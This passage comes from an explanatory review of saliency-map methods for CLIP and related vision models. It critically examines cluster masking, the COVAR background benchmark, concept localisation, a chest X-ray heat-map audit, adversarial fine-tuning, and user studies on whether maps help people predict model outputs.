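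| Image | "Granny Smith" | "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| Apple without a label | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Labelled apple, case A | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Labelled apple, case B | 0.20 | 0.27 |

In both cases "iPod" leads by 0.07, so the ratio of the two probabilities is the same. In case A, the apple matches its name as well as before and the label adds a stronger match, which fits the researchers' account. In case B, the label also weakens the match with the apple. The map for "Granny Smith" could highlight the apple in either case, since it shows which parts of the image support that prompt, not how strong the support is. The raw cosines would distinguish the two cases.

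Even case A wouldn't show that CLIP distinguishes an iPod from the word "iPod". The photo contains no iPod, so a bright label on the map for "iPod" means that CLIP used the writing as evidence of the device, which is the confusion the attack exploits. A more direct test would add a prompt such as "an apple with a paper label that says iPod" and check whether it scores higher than "an iPod".

Chen and colleagues are right that classification forces a choice, even when either answer would be reasonable, as it would be if a real iPod lay beside the apple. But to explain the choice, a map should show how each region affects the lead of one prompt over the other. In case A, removing the label would turn the iPod's lead of 0.07 into a deficit of 0.05, so the label would dominate such a map. A gradient method could produce a similar map by taking the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

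The conclusion also rests on one photo. Repeating the experiment with many objects and words would show how often both maps highlight their targets. Adding a blank label would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of covering part of the apple.

### Masking groups of similar patches

Agarwal and colleagues also change the evidence available to CLIP, but they do it inside the image encoder. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works as follows:

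1. Run the photo through the encoder and sort the patch vectors into K groups with K-means, a procedure that puts similar vectors together. The published examples use seven groups.
2. Run the encoder again for each group, blocking all attention to the group's patches in every layer and every head.
3. Record how far the matching score drops.
4. Divide each drop by the sum of the drops and give the result to every patch in the group.

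CCI blocks attention by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. It doesn't paint over any pixels, so the result can't depend on a fill colour. However, CLIP wasn't trained with missing patches, so the encoder still runs outside its training conditions.

With seven groups, a map takes eight forward passes, compared with 197 for masking the patches of ViT-B/16 one at a time. Grouping may also help when evidence occurs twice. Two dogs in a photo are likely to have similar patch vectors and fall into the same group, so CCI would hide them together. But all patches in a group get the same value, even if they show different things.

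Dividing by the total in step 4 can give misleading percentages when masking a group raises the score. If three groups produce drops of 0.08, 0.02 and −0.05, the total is 0.05 and the shares are 160, 40 and −100 per cent. The ranking is still correct, but the percentages are no longer shares of a meaningful total.

CCI had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet, 0.181 against 0.246. The two scores may not be comparable, because the figures for the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues, who may have filled in the deleted pixels differently.

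### What CCI found about backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to question CounterAnimals, a benchmark that splits animal photos into an easy and a hard set to measure CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photos and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. Using CCI, they attributed 6.23 per cent of the errors in the easy set and 7.26 per cent of those in the hard set to the background. They concluded that most of the gap in accuracy had other causes, such as pose and confusion between similar species.

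They then built COVAR, a benchmark with controlled changes. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place the object from each photo in 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They also made eleven variants of each image, with changes such as flips, new viewpoints and different object sizes, for a total of 396,000 images.

To classify an error, the researchers made a CCI map for the class CLIP had predicted and compared it with outlines of the object and the background. If the map fell on the object, they used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and correct classes look alike. The table shows the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as percentages. The last two columns are shares of the errors.

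| Images | Accuracy | Background errors | Similar-class errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2 | 15.6 | 43.7 |
| New background, flipped vertically | 35.2 | 14.2 | 37.9 |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| New background and object size | 25.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |

Changing the viewpoint halved the accuracy but had little effect on the share of background errors, while changing the object's size more than doubled that share. The pattern was the same across the 18 models tested. Their share of background errors ranged from 14.0 to 36.0 per cent on the images with new backgrounds, and from 28.4 to 50.7 per cent when the object's size also changed. Even ViT-bigG, one of the largest models, had a share of 32.7 per cent with changed object sizes.

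The accuracy figures suggest that the background matters more than the maps indicate. Accuracy averaged 23.78 points lower on the new backgrounds than on the original photos, where it must have been about 76 per cent. The error rate therefore rose from about 24 to 48 per cent. If the background caused the whole increase, it accounts for about half of the errors, yet CCI attributes only 15.6 per cent to it.

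One explanation is that a map for the predicted class shows the evidence for the wrong answer but can't show what evidence was missing for the right one. If CLIP calls a swan in a kitchen a goose, the map may highlight the bird, and the error is counted as confusion between similar classes, even though water in the background might have been enough to make CLIP choose "swan". The editing model may also have damaged some of the objects, in which case the new backgrounds caused only part of the drop in accuracy. With new backgrounds, some classes lost almost no accuracy and others lost more than 50 points.

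The shares for small objects are also uncertain because larger patches make the maps coarser. Among models trained on the same data, ViT-B/32 had a background share of 50.7 per cent with changed object sizes, compared with 30.5 per cent for ViT-B/16. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background, but the difference could also come from the coarser maps. ViT-B/32 used an 8 by 8 grid, so seven groups would contain about nine patches each. If the object fills one patch and the other eight in its group show background, the group's IoU is 0.11 with the object and 0.125 with the background. A rule that picks the larger overlap would count this as a background error, even if only the object had affected the score.

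### Scores for parts that aren't visible

COVAR's shares come from CCI's own maps, so errors in the maps carry over to the results. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured reliance on other cues from matching scores alone. They studied classifiers that use CLIP to check an image for named parts, such as a beak or a tail, and then infer the class from the results. The classifiers are built on the assumption that a high score for "tail" means a tail is visible.

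The researchers compared images of one class with the part visible, images of the same class with the part out of view, and images of another class that doesn't have the part. They repeated this for many combinations of classes and parts in three collections, including CUB (birds) and MonumAI (monuments). The scores in the table are cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the part had the higher average score.

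| Collection | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

CLIP gives a bird almost the same score for its tail whether or not the tail is visible, but it gives a clearly lower score to a bird from a class without that part. It is evidently responding to the rest of the bird. A failure rate of 50 per cent is chance level.

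Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. Photos in which a part is out of view are more often close-ups, and close-ups tend to get higher scores. A visible tail may therefore raise the score while the greater distance lowers it. Cropping or masking the part in otherwise identical photos would avoid this problem.

If CLIP scores "tail" from a bird's head and body, a faithful map for "tail" must highlight them. A bright area on a faithful map therefore doesn't prove that the named part is there.

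Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the object from that of its context. They split the matching score into contributions from each patch, attention head and layer, and set aside isolated spikes, which they regard as global information with no meaningful position. They then gave more weight to heads whose contributions overlapped well with annotated parts in a set of example images. The weighted contributions make up an "object" score, and what remains makes up a "context" score.

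The object score was only slightly better at detecting whether a part was visible. On ImageNet, the chance that an image with the part scored higher than one without it rose from 49.5 to 59.6 per cent, and on CUB it rose from 48.5 to 53.3. The maps also improved, with mean IoU for whole objects rising from 57.14 to 60.22. Part of that gain was to be expected, because the researchers chose the weights by overlap with annotations. The gain shows that some heads follow objects more closely than others, but CLIP's matching score still includes all of them.

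### An audit of medical heat maps

Patch masking can also check heat maps directly, by comparing them with the regions that change the output when masked. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) makes this comparison for models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged.

The audited models either generate text or classify X-rays, so none is of CLIP's type. Two of the text-generating models contain a CLIP-type image encoder (SigLIP in MedGemma and BiomedCLIP-CXR in LLaVA-RAD), but their heat maps explain the generated answers rather than an image-text matching score. The results therefore don't carry over directly to maps for CLIP.

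The audit used three tests:

- **Control boxes.** On 637 X-rays, the researchers measured how much of a radiologist's box the map's brightest areas covered. They compared this with boxes that they had shifted, moved far away or resized at random.
- **Radiologists' masks.** On 643 X-rays, they measured how much of the map lay inside the outline of the abnormality.
- **Patch occlusion.** They divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covered each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. This took 256 forward passes per case. They then compared the resulting map with the heat map.

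In the first test, the base version of MedGemma covered 3.7 per cent of the correct boxes, less than in any control (4.2 to 5.2 per cent). In the second, no text-generating model placed more than 22 per cent of a map inside the radiologist's outline.

The next table gives results from patch occlusion. The correlation measures how closely attention and occlusion agree in ranking the patches, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The fine-tuned versions of MedGemma, with changes to either five layers or all 34, answer reworded questions more consistently.

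| Model | Correlation | Occlusion effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

LLaVA-RAD is the only model whose attention correlates positively with its occlusion map, but the correlation is slight and the map contains almost nothing. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore consider a heat map good only if the model uses the image and the bright areas are the ones that change the answer when covered. None of the text-generating models they evaluated met both conditions.

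Changing the saliency method didn't help much. Rollout, attention multiplied by its gradient, and integrated gradients all correlated negatively with the size of the occlusion effect for MedGemma. RISE's correlation was close to zero because the models hardly reacted to its random masks.

The negative correlations are small, and they didn't recur on a second collection of X-rays, where MedGemma's three versions scored between 0.053 and 0.061. The evidence for little or no agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for disagreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion map, because covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in both lungs or spreads over many patches.

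A sixth text-generating model, CheXagent, specialises in chest X-rays and doesn't expose the attention needed for a heat map, so the researchers covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with covering a random box of the same size. The difference was negligible on the first collection but large on the second. The model can sometimes rely on the right region, even though no attention map can show this.

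Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays served as controls, and Sadanandan and Behzadan state that both passed all three tests. If so, a failure can't be due to X-rays or to tests that no map could pass. When discussing the results, however, they claim only that one of the classifiers passed the tests with annotations and an insertion test. Its insertion score was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random ranking.

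The test with radiologists' masks doesn't clearly separate the classifiers from the text-generating models. Among the classifiers' results, the map's brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5 per cent of cases, and 20.9 per cent of the map lay inside it. For the fully tuned MedGemma, the figures were 42.9 and 21.4 per cent. The classifiers count as passing because their maps beat shuffled ones by a statistically significant margin, but some of MedGemma's maps also beat shuffled ones. Patch occlusion provides stronger evidence against the text-generating models.

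### Training CLIP to produce clearer maps

When a map looks poor, a developer can change the model instead of the saliency method. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, trained CLIP's image encoder to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to disrupt its output. Leaving out some random noise that they add for smoothness, the training objective is:

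min over weights of max over δ of [½‖f(x + δ) − v‖² − h(δ)]

Here x is the image, δ the pixel change, f the encoder being trained and v the original CLIP's vector for the intact image. The term h(δ) penalises large changes and rules out any above a fixed limit. For each image, the procedure searches for the change that moves f's vector furthest from v, then adjusts f's weights to move that vector back towards v. It uses no captions and does not change the text encoder.

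This training affects saliency maps because a gradient measures how much tiny pixel changes alter the score. An encoder that is insensitive to most such changes has small gradients at most pixels. Gong and colleagues show that their choice of h approximately penalizes the total size of the gradients, which concentrates them in a few places. The training therefore directly encourages clean gradient maps.

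They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested the maps on outlined ImageNet photos, using ViT-B/16. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Pointing game, before | After | AP, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 25.77 | 71.15 | 34.45 | 59.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00 | 73.98 | 49.18 | 62.34 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 | 87.40 | 76.82 | 78.34 |

Pixel gradients improved greatly, while Grad-ECLIP, which already localised objects well on the original model, barely changed. A user who only wants to find the object therefore has little reason to retrain CLIP. Grad-CAM's results also depend heavily on how it is implemented. Zhao and colleagues had reported a pointing-game score of only 18.5 per cent for it on the same photos and backbone.

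The fine-tuning that improved localisation also reduced accuracy. With ViT-L/14, average zero-shot accuracy on other image collections fell from 72.95 to 70.11 per cent at the smallest perturbation limit and to 60.99 per cent at the largest. Accuracy on some collections fell much more. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, it dropped from 62.65 to 31.61 per cent even at the smallest limit. Fine-tuning also made CLIP much harder to attack. Under the stronger of two attacks, the original model classified every image incorrectly, while the most heavily tuned version classified 33.14 per cent correctly on average.

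Gong and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell faster with maps from the fine-tuned model, so its maps marked more of the information useful for the task. As with other retraining tests, this doesn't show that the original CLIP used that information.

They interpret the noisy maps as a sign that the original CLIP relied on patterns people can't easily recognise. If they are right, a noisy map could accurately describe the original model, while the cleaner map describes a model that works differently. Fine-tuning then makes sense for someone who will use the new model and can accept its lower accuracy, but the new model's maps can't explain decisions the original CLIP made.

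### Better overlap without better faithfulness

In October 2026, Akter and colleagues tested whether training that improves localisation also makes maps more faithful. They used Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 brain-scan classifier, not from CLIP. The 3,064 scans came from 233 patients and covered three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours.

The study compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards consistent maps. For example, flipping a scan should flip its map. The training didn't use the tumour outlines. Each figure in the table is an average over five splits of the patients into training and test groups.

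| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of overlap improved, as did the insertion score, but the deletion score got worse, and a test that removes whole regions in ranked order showed no difference. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap with the tumour should not count as evidence of greater faithfulness.

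The study is too small to show that faithfulness stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores typically varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between the five divisions, more than the 0.05 difference between the two kinds of training. The researchers used only one random starting point, and they didn't measure whether the maps had become more consistent, which was the aim of the training.

The dataset nevertheless gives a reason to judge whether a map looks medically sensible separately from whether it shows the evidence the classifier used. Earlier research found that tumour type can be predicted partly from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. Both classifiers recognised pituitary tumours with over 94 per cent accuracy, but the brightest point of their maps lay on the tumour in less than 13 per cent of cases. If a classifier relies on the surrounding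 anatomy, moving the bright area onto the tumour makes its map less accurate, even though the map looks more medically sensible.

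## Whether the maps help people

Saliency maps are meant for people, so researchers also test them on people. They ask participants whether a map looks right, whether it matches where they would look themselves, or what the map leads them to expect the model to do. The same map can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In the beach photo, a map for "a dog" that highlights the dog and some of the sand may look untidy, and few people would look at the sand to find a dog. But someone who sees the map can correctly predict that covering the sand will lower CLIP's score.

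### What researchers ask

The user study in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a saliency method for image classifiers, had participants judge heat maps by appearance. They chose the map with the "clearest and most accurate explanation" and were told to prefer maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad. People can judge how clear a map is, but they would probably reject a faithful map for the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark.

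A map can also look right for the wrong prompt. Bilgiç et al. point out that maps for CLIP often highlight a dog when the prompt is "cat". They explain this by splitting the text vector for "cat" into a part that points the same way as "dog" and a part at right angles to it. If θ is the angle between the two text vectors, any map that depends linearly on the text vector satisfies:

map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for the remaining part

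The cosine similarity between text embeddings averaged 0.59 across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so much of one class's map can carry over to another's. Bilgiç et al. call this a hallucinated explanation. However, the dot product behind CLIP's score carries over in the same way, so a dog in a photo may really be why the photo scores fairly high for "cat". Participants who only see maps for correct prompts can't tell whether a map would change if the prompt did.

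*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares where people look with predictions from CLIP. The predictions are scores for each pair of a text token and an image patch. The comparison is useful for studying human perception, but a faithful map doesn't have to match human gaze.

When people are asked to predict a model's output, researchers can check their answers against the actual output. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), participants judged which of two partly hidden versions of a photo would get the higher classification score. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and showed each group maps from a different method, so the methods could be compared directly.

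### Earlier studies of image classifiers

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. It included only studies that measured how well people performed a task, and left out ratings of trust or clarity. The maps sometimes helped, but many studies found no effect, and in some the maps made people perform worse.

Saliency maps helped more often when people had to predict the model's behaviour or find its faults than when they had to classify images with its help. In tasks about the model, the maps usually helped only when the model was wrong, while in classification they usually helped only when it was right. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect.

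Müller also found that automatic scores for faithfulness and for overlap with areas that people had selected typically disagreed with the results of user studies. She cites a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which maps increased people's trust in a model without improving the results of working with it. In a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, people tended to accept the model's wrong predictions uncritically.

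An automatic score can measure faithfulness well and still be only weakly linked to user performance. For example, a map may correctly show that a model used a bird's head but not whether the head's shape or colour mattered, which the user may need to know. Müller also set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing, so some of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

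*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested whether saliency maps helped people predict a classifier's output. Among the 64 participants, those who saw maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

### Guessing which caption CLIP prefers

Zhao and colleagues have since run a prediction test on CLIP itself, using Grad-ECLIP maps. They showed 34 participants ten images with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would give the higher matching score. Each participant judged five images without maps and then five with them. Accuracy rose from 67.6 to 80.0 per cent.

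Thirty-four people answered five questions in each condition, so these percentages correspond to 115 and 136 correct answers out of 170. Participants gave 21 more correct answers with the maps, or about 0.6 per person. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so participants could already predict CLIP fairly well from the captions and image alone.

Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.032 from a paired t-test (t = 1.904, 33 degrees of freedom). These figures fit a one-sided test, which can detect only whether the maps help. A two-sided test, which can also detect whether they mislead, gives a p-value of about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two-sided test is the better choice here because misleading maps are common in Müller's review. The corresponding 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −1 to 26 percentage points.

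The order of the conditions is a bigger problem, because the set with maps always came second. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that the maps wouldn't influence the answers given without them. But participants saw a few examples with CLIP's actual scores before each set, so by the time they used the maps, they had seen more examples and had practised on five questions. The images in each set varied between participants, so the gain can't come from easier images in the second set, but some of it could come from practice. A second group that answered both sets without maps would have shown how large the effect of practice was.

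The study also used only ten images. Each appeared 17 times with a map and 17 times without, so two images that each gained ten or eleven correct answers would explain the whole improvement. The t-test treats the participants, but not the images, as a sample of a larger population, so it doesn't show that the result would hold for other images.

Participants didn't see maps from any other method, so the study can't show that Grad-ECLIP helps more than CLIP Surgery or RISE would. It also can't show that the content of the maps mattered, since any highlighting might have made people examine the images more carefully. Showing some participants maps made for other images would test this.

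The benefit probably also depends on how the captions differ. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues made maps for phrases with a wrong word, such as "white horse" for a photo without a white horse. These maps were almost the same as the maps for "horse" alone, although CLIP usually gave the wrong phrase a lower score. In such cases, the maps would do little to help people predict which of two captions CLIP prefers. The maps should help more when the captions name different objects and CLIP responds clearly to only one.

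### Ranking maps of paintings

Schneider's online survey, held in June and July 2025, asked people about location rather than prediction. The 33 participants were students at the universities of Munich and Göttingen, with an average age of 42. Most had some training in art history, but 62.5 per cent described their knowledge as basic, for example from introductory courses.

Participants saw seven artworks, each with two prompts, such as "snake" and "arm outstretched" for Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*. For each prompt, they marked the relevant areas with the mouse, then ranked the maps of seven methods by how well each matched those areas. Schneider randomised the order of the tasks and of the maps.

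She measured agreement between participants with Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of participants, n the number of maps, Rᵢ the sum of map i's ranks and R̄ the average of these sums. W is 1 if everyone ranks the maps in the same order and 0 if all the maps have the same sum. For example, if three people rank three maps identically, the sums are 3, 6 and 9, and W is 1. If one of the three reverses the order, the sums are 5, 6 and 7, and W falls to 0.11.

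Agreement was high for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* (W = 0.83), the snake (0.71) and the left foot in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (0.62). It was low for "lustful" and "Sphinx". A high W means that people ranked the maps in a similar order, though they may have thought none of them was good.

More than a third of the participants left some rankings incomplete, so Schneider used a statistical method to predict the missing ranks from the available answers. This may have affected the measured agreement. The number of people in the analysis is also slightly unclear, because the published share with missing ranks, 37.93 per cent, matches 11 people out of 29 but no whole number of people out of 33.

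CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest on average, followed closely by gScoreCAM. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked lowest. Participants with basic knowledge preferred CLIP Surgery, and those with more training slightly preferred LeGrad, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The same four methods had also scored higher than the other three when Schneider compared their maps with annotated boxes. She concludes that small user studies can support robust comparisons of methods. The result suggests that the box scores reflect people's judgement of where things are. But the two tests measure nearly the same thing, because participants ranked the maps against areas they had just marked. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence about what CLIP's scores depended on, or about whether the maps would help someone predict them.

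Participants' mistakes also affected the standard they used. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary, so a map that highlighted only the Virgin would have looked incomplete to them. In Petrus Christus's *A Goldsmith in his Shop*, far fewer marked the red wedding girdle hanging over the ledge than the belt around the woman's hips, although both fit the prompt "girdle".

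### Looking for bias with heat maps

Outside user studies, developers use saliency maps to look for faults in their models. The first version of *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. This led the researchers to check the training images, where they found evidence of gender bias that didn't depend on the maps: 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They then added images of female doctors and male nurses.

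A post on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI safety, proposes a similar use of Grad-ECLIP. *Part 1: Enhancing Inner Alignment in CLIP Vision Transformers* starts from the claim that CLIP focuses too much on the chest in images of semi-nude women. The project uses 280 photos from SOBEM, a database for research on sexual objectification. Half show semi-nude women, and half show the same women wearing a shirt. Each photo has a prompt describing the emotion on the woman's face.

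An earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues (2023) gives the claim some support. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the study used the same database and found that CLIP models associated emotion less strongly with the partly clothed women. The models' saliency maps also shifted from the face to the chest. The association test is the stronger evidence of bias because it measures the models' output directly.

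The LessWrong post's abstract describes a plan to measure how much Grad-ECLIP maps overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the chest, before and after changing CLIP. But the results section contains no maps, overlap scores or measurements of reduced bias. The author's LessWrong page listed no second part as of February 2026.

The published results concern sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The author compared these features between the two groups of photos and reports a "large effect size" of 0.516 for one of the autoencoders, with a p-value of about one in a billion. Judging from the other figures in the table, 0.516 seems to be the probability that a random activation from one group is higher than one from the other. It would be 0.5 by chance, so the difference is tiny, and the p-value is low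 mainly because the comparison used so many activations. Even a large difference wouldn't establish bias, because a feature that detects bare skin should respond differently to the two groups.

Even if the planned maps highlight the chest, the main question will remain open. Grad-ECLIP's single-head maps may not correctly describe the original CLIP. The bright area might also appear for every prompt, and then it would be little evidence about emotion. If the overlap falls after the author changes the model, the drop may only reflect more diffuse maps.

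CLIP's matching scores can test the claim more directly. Suppose a prompt for a happy woman scores 0.25 on a photo with a shirt and 0.22 on the paired photo without one. If covering the chest in both photos closes this gap, and covering an area of the same size elsewhere doesn't, the chest is probably responsible. If the gap remains, CLIP may be responding to bare shoulders or to the type of photo. Repeating the test with paired photos of men would show whether the effect is specific to women, and using several emotions and wordings would show whether it depends on one prompt.
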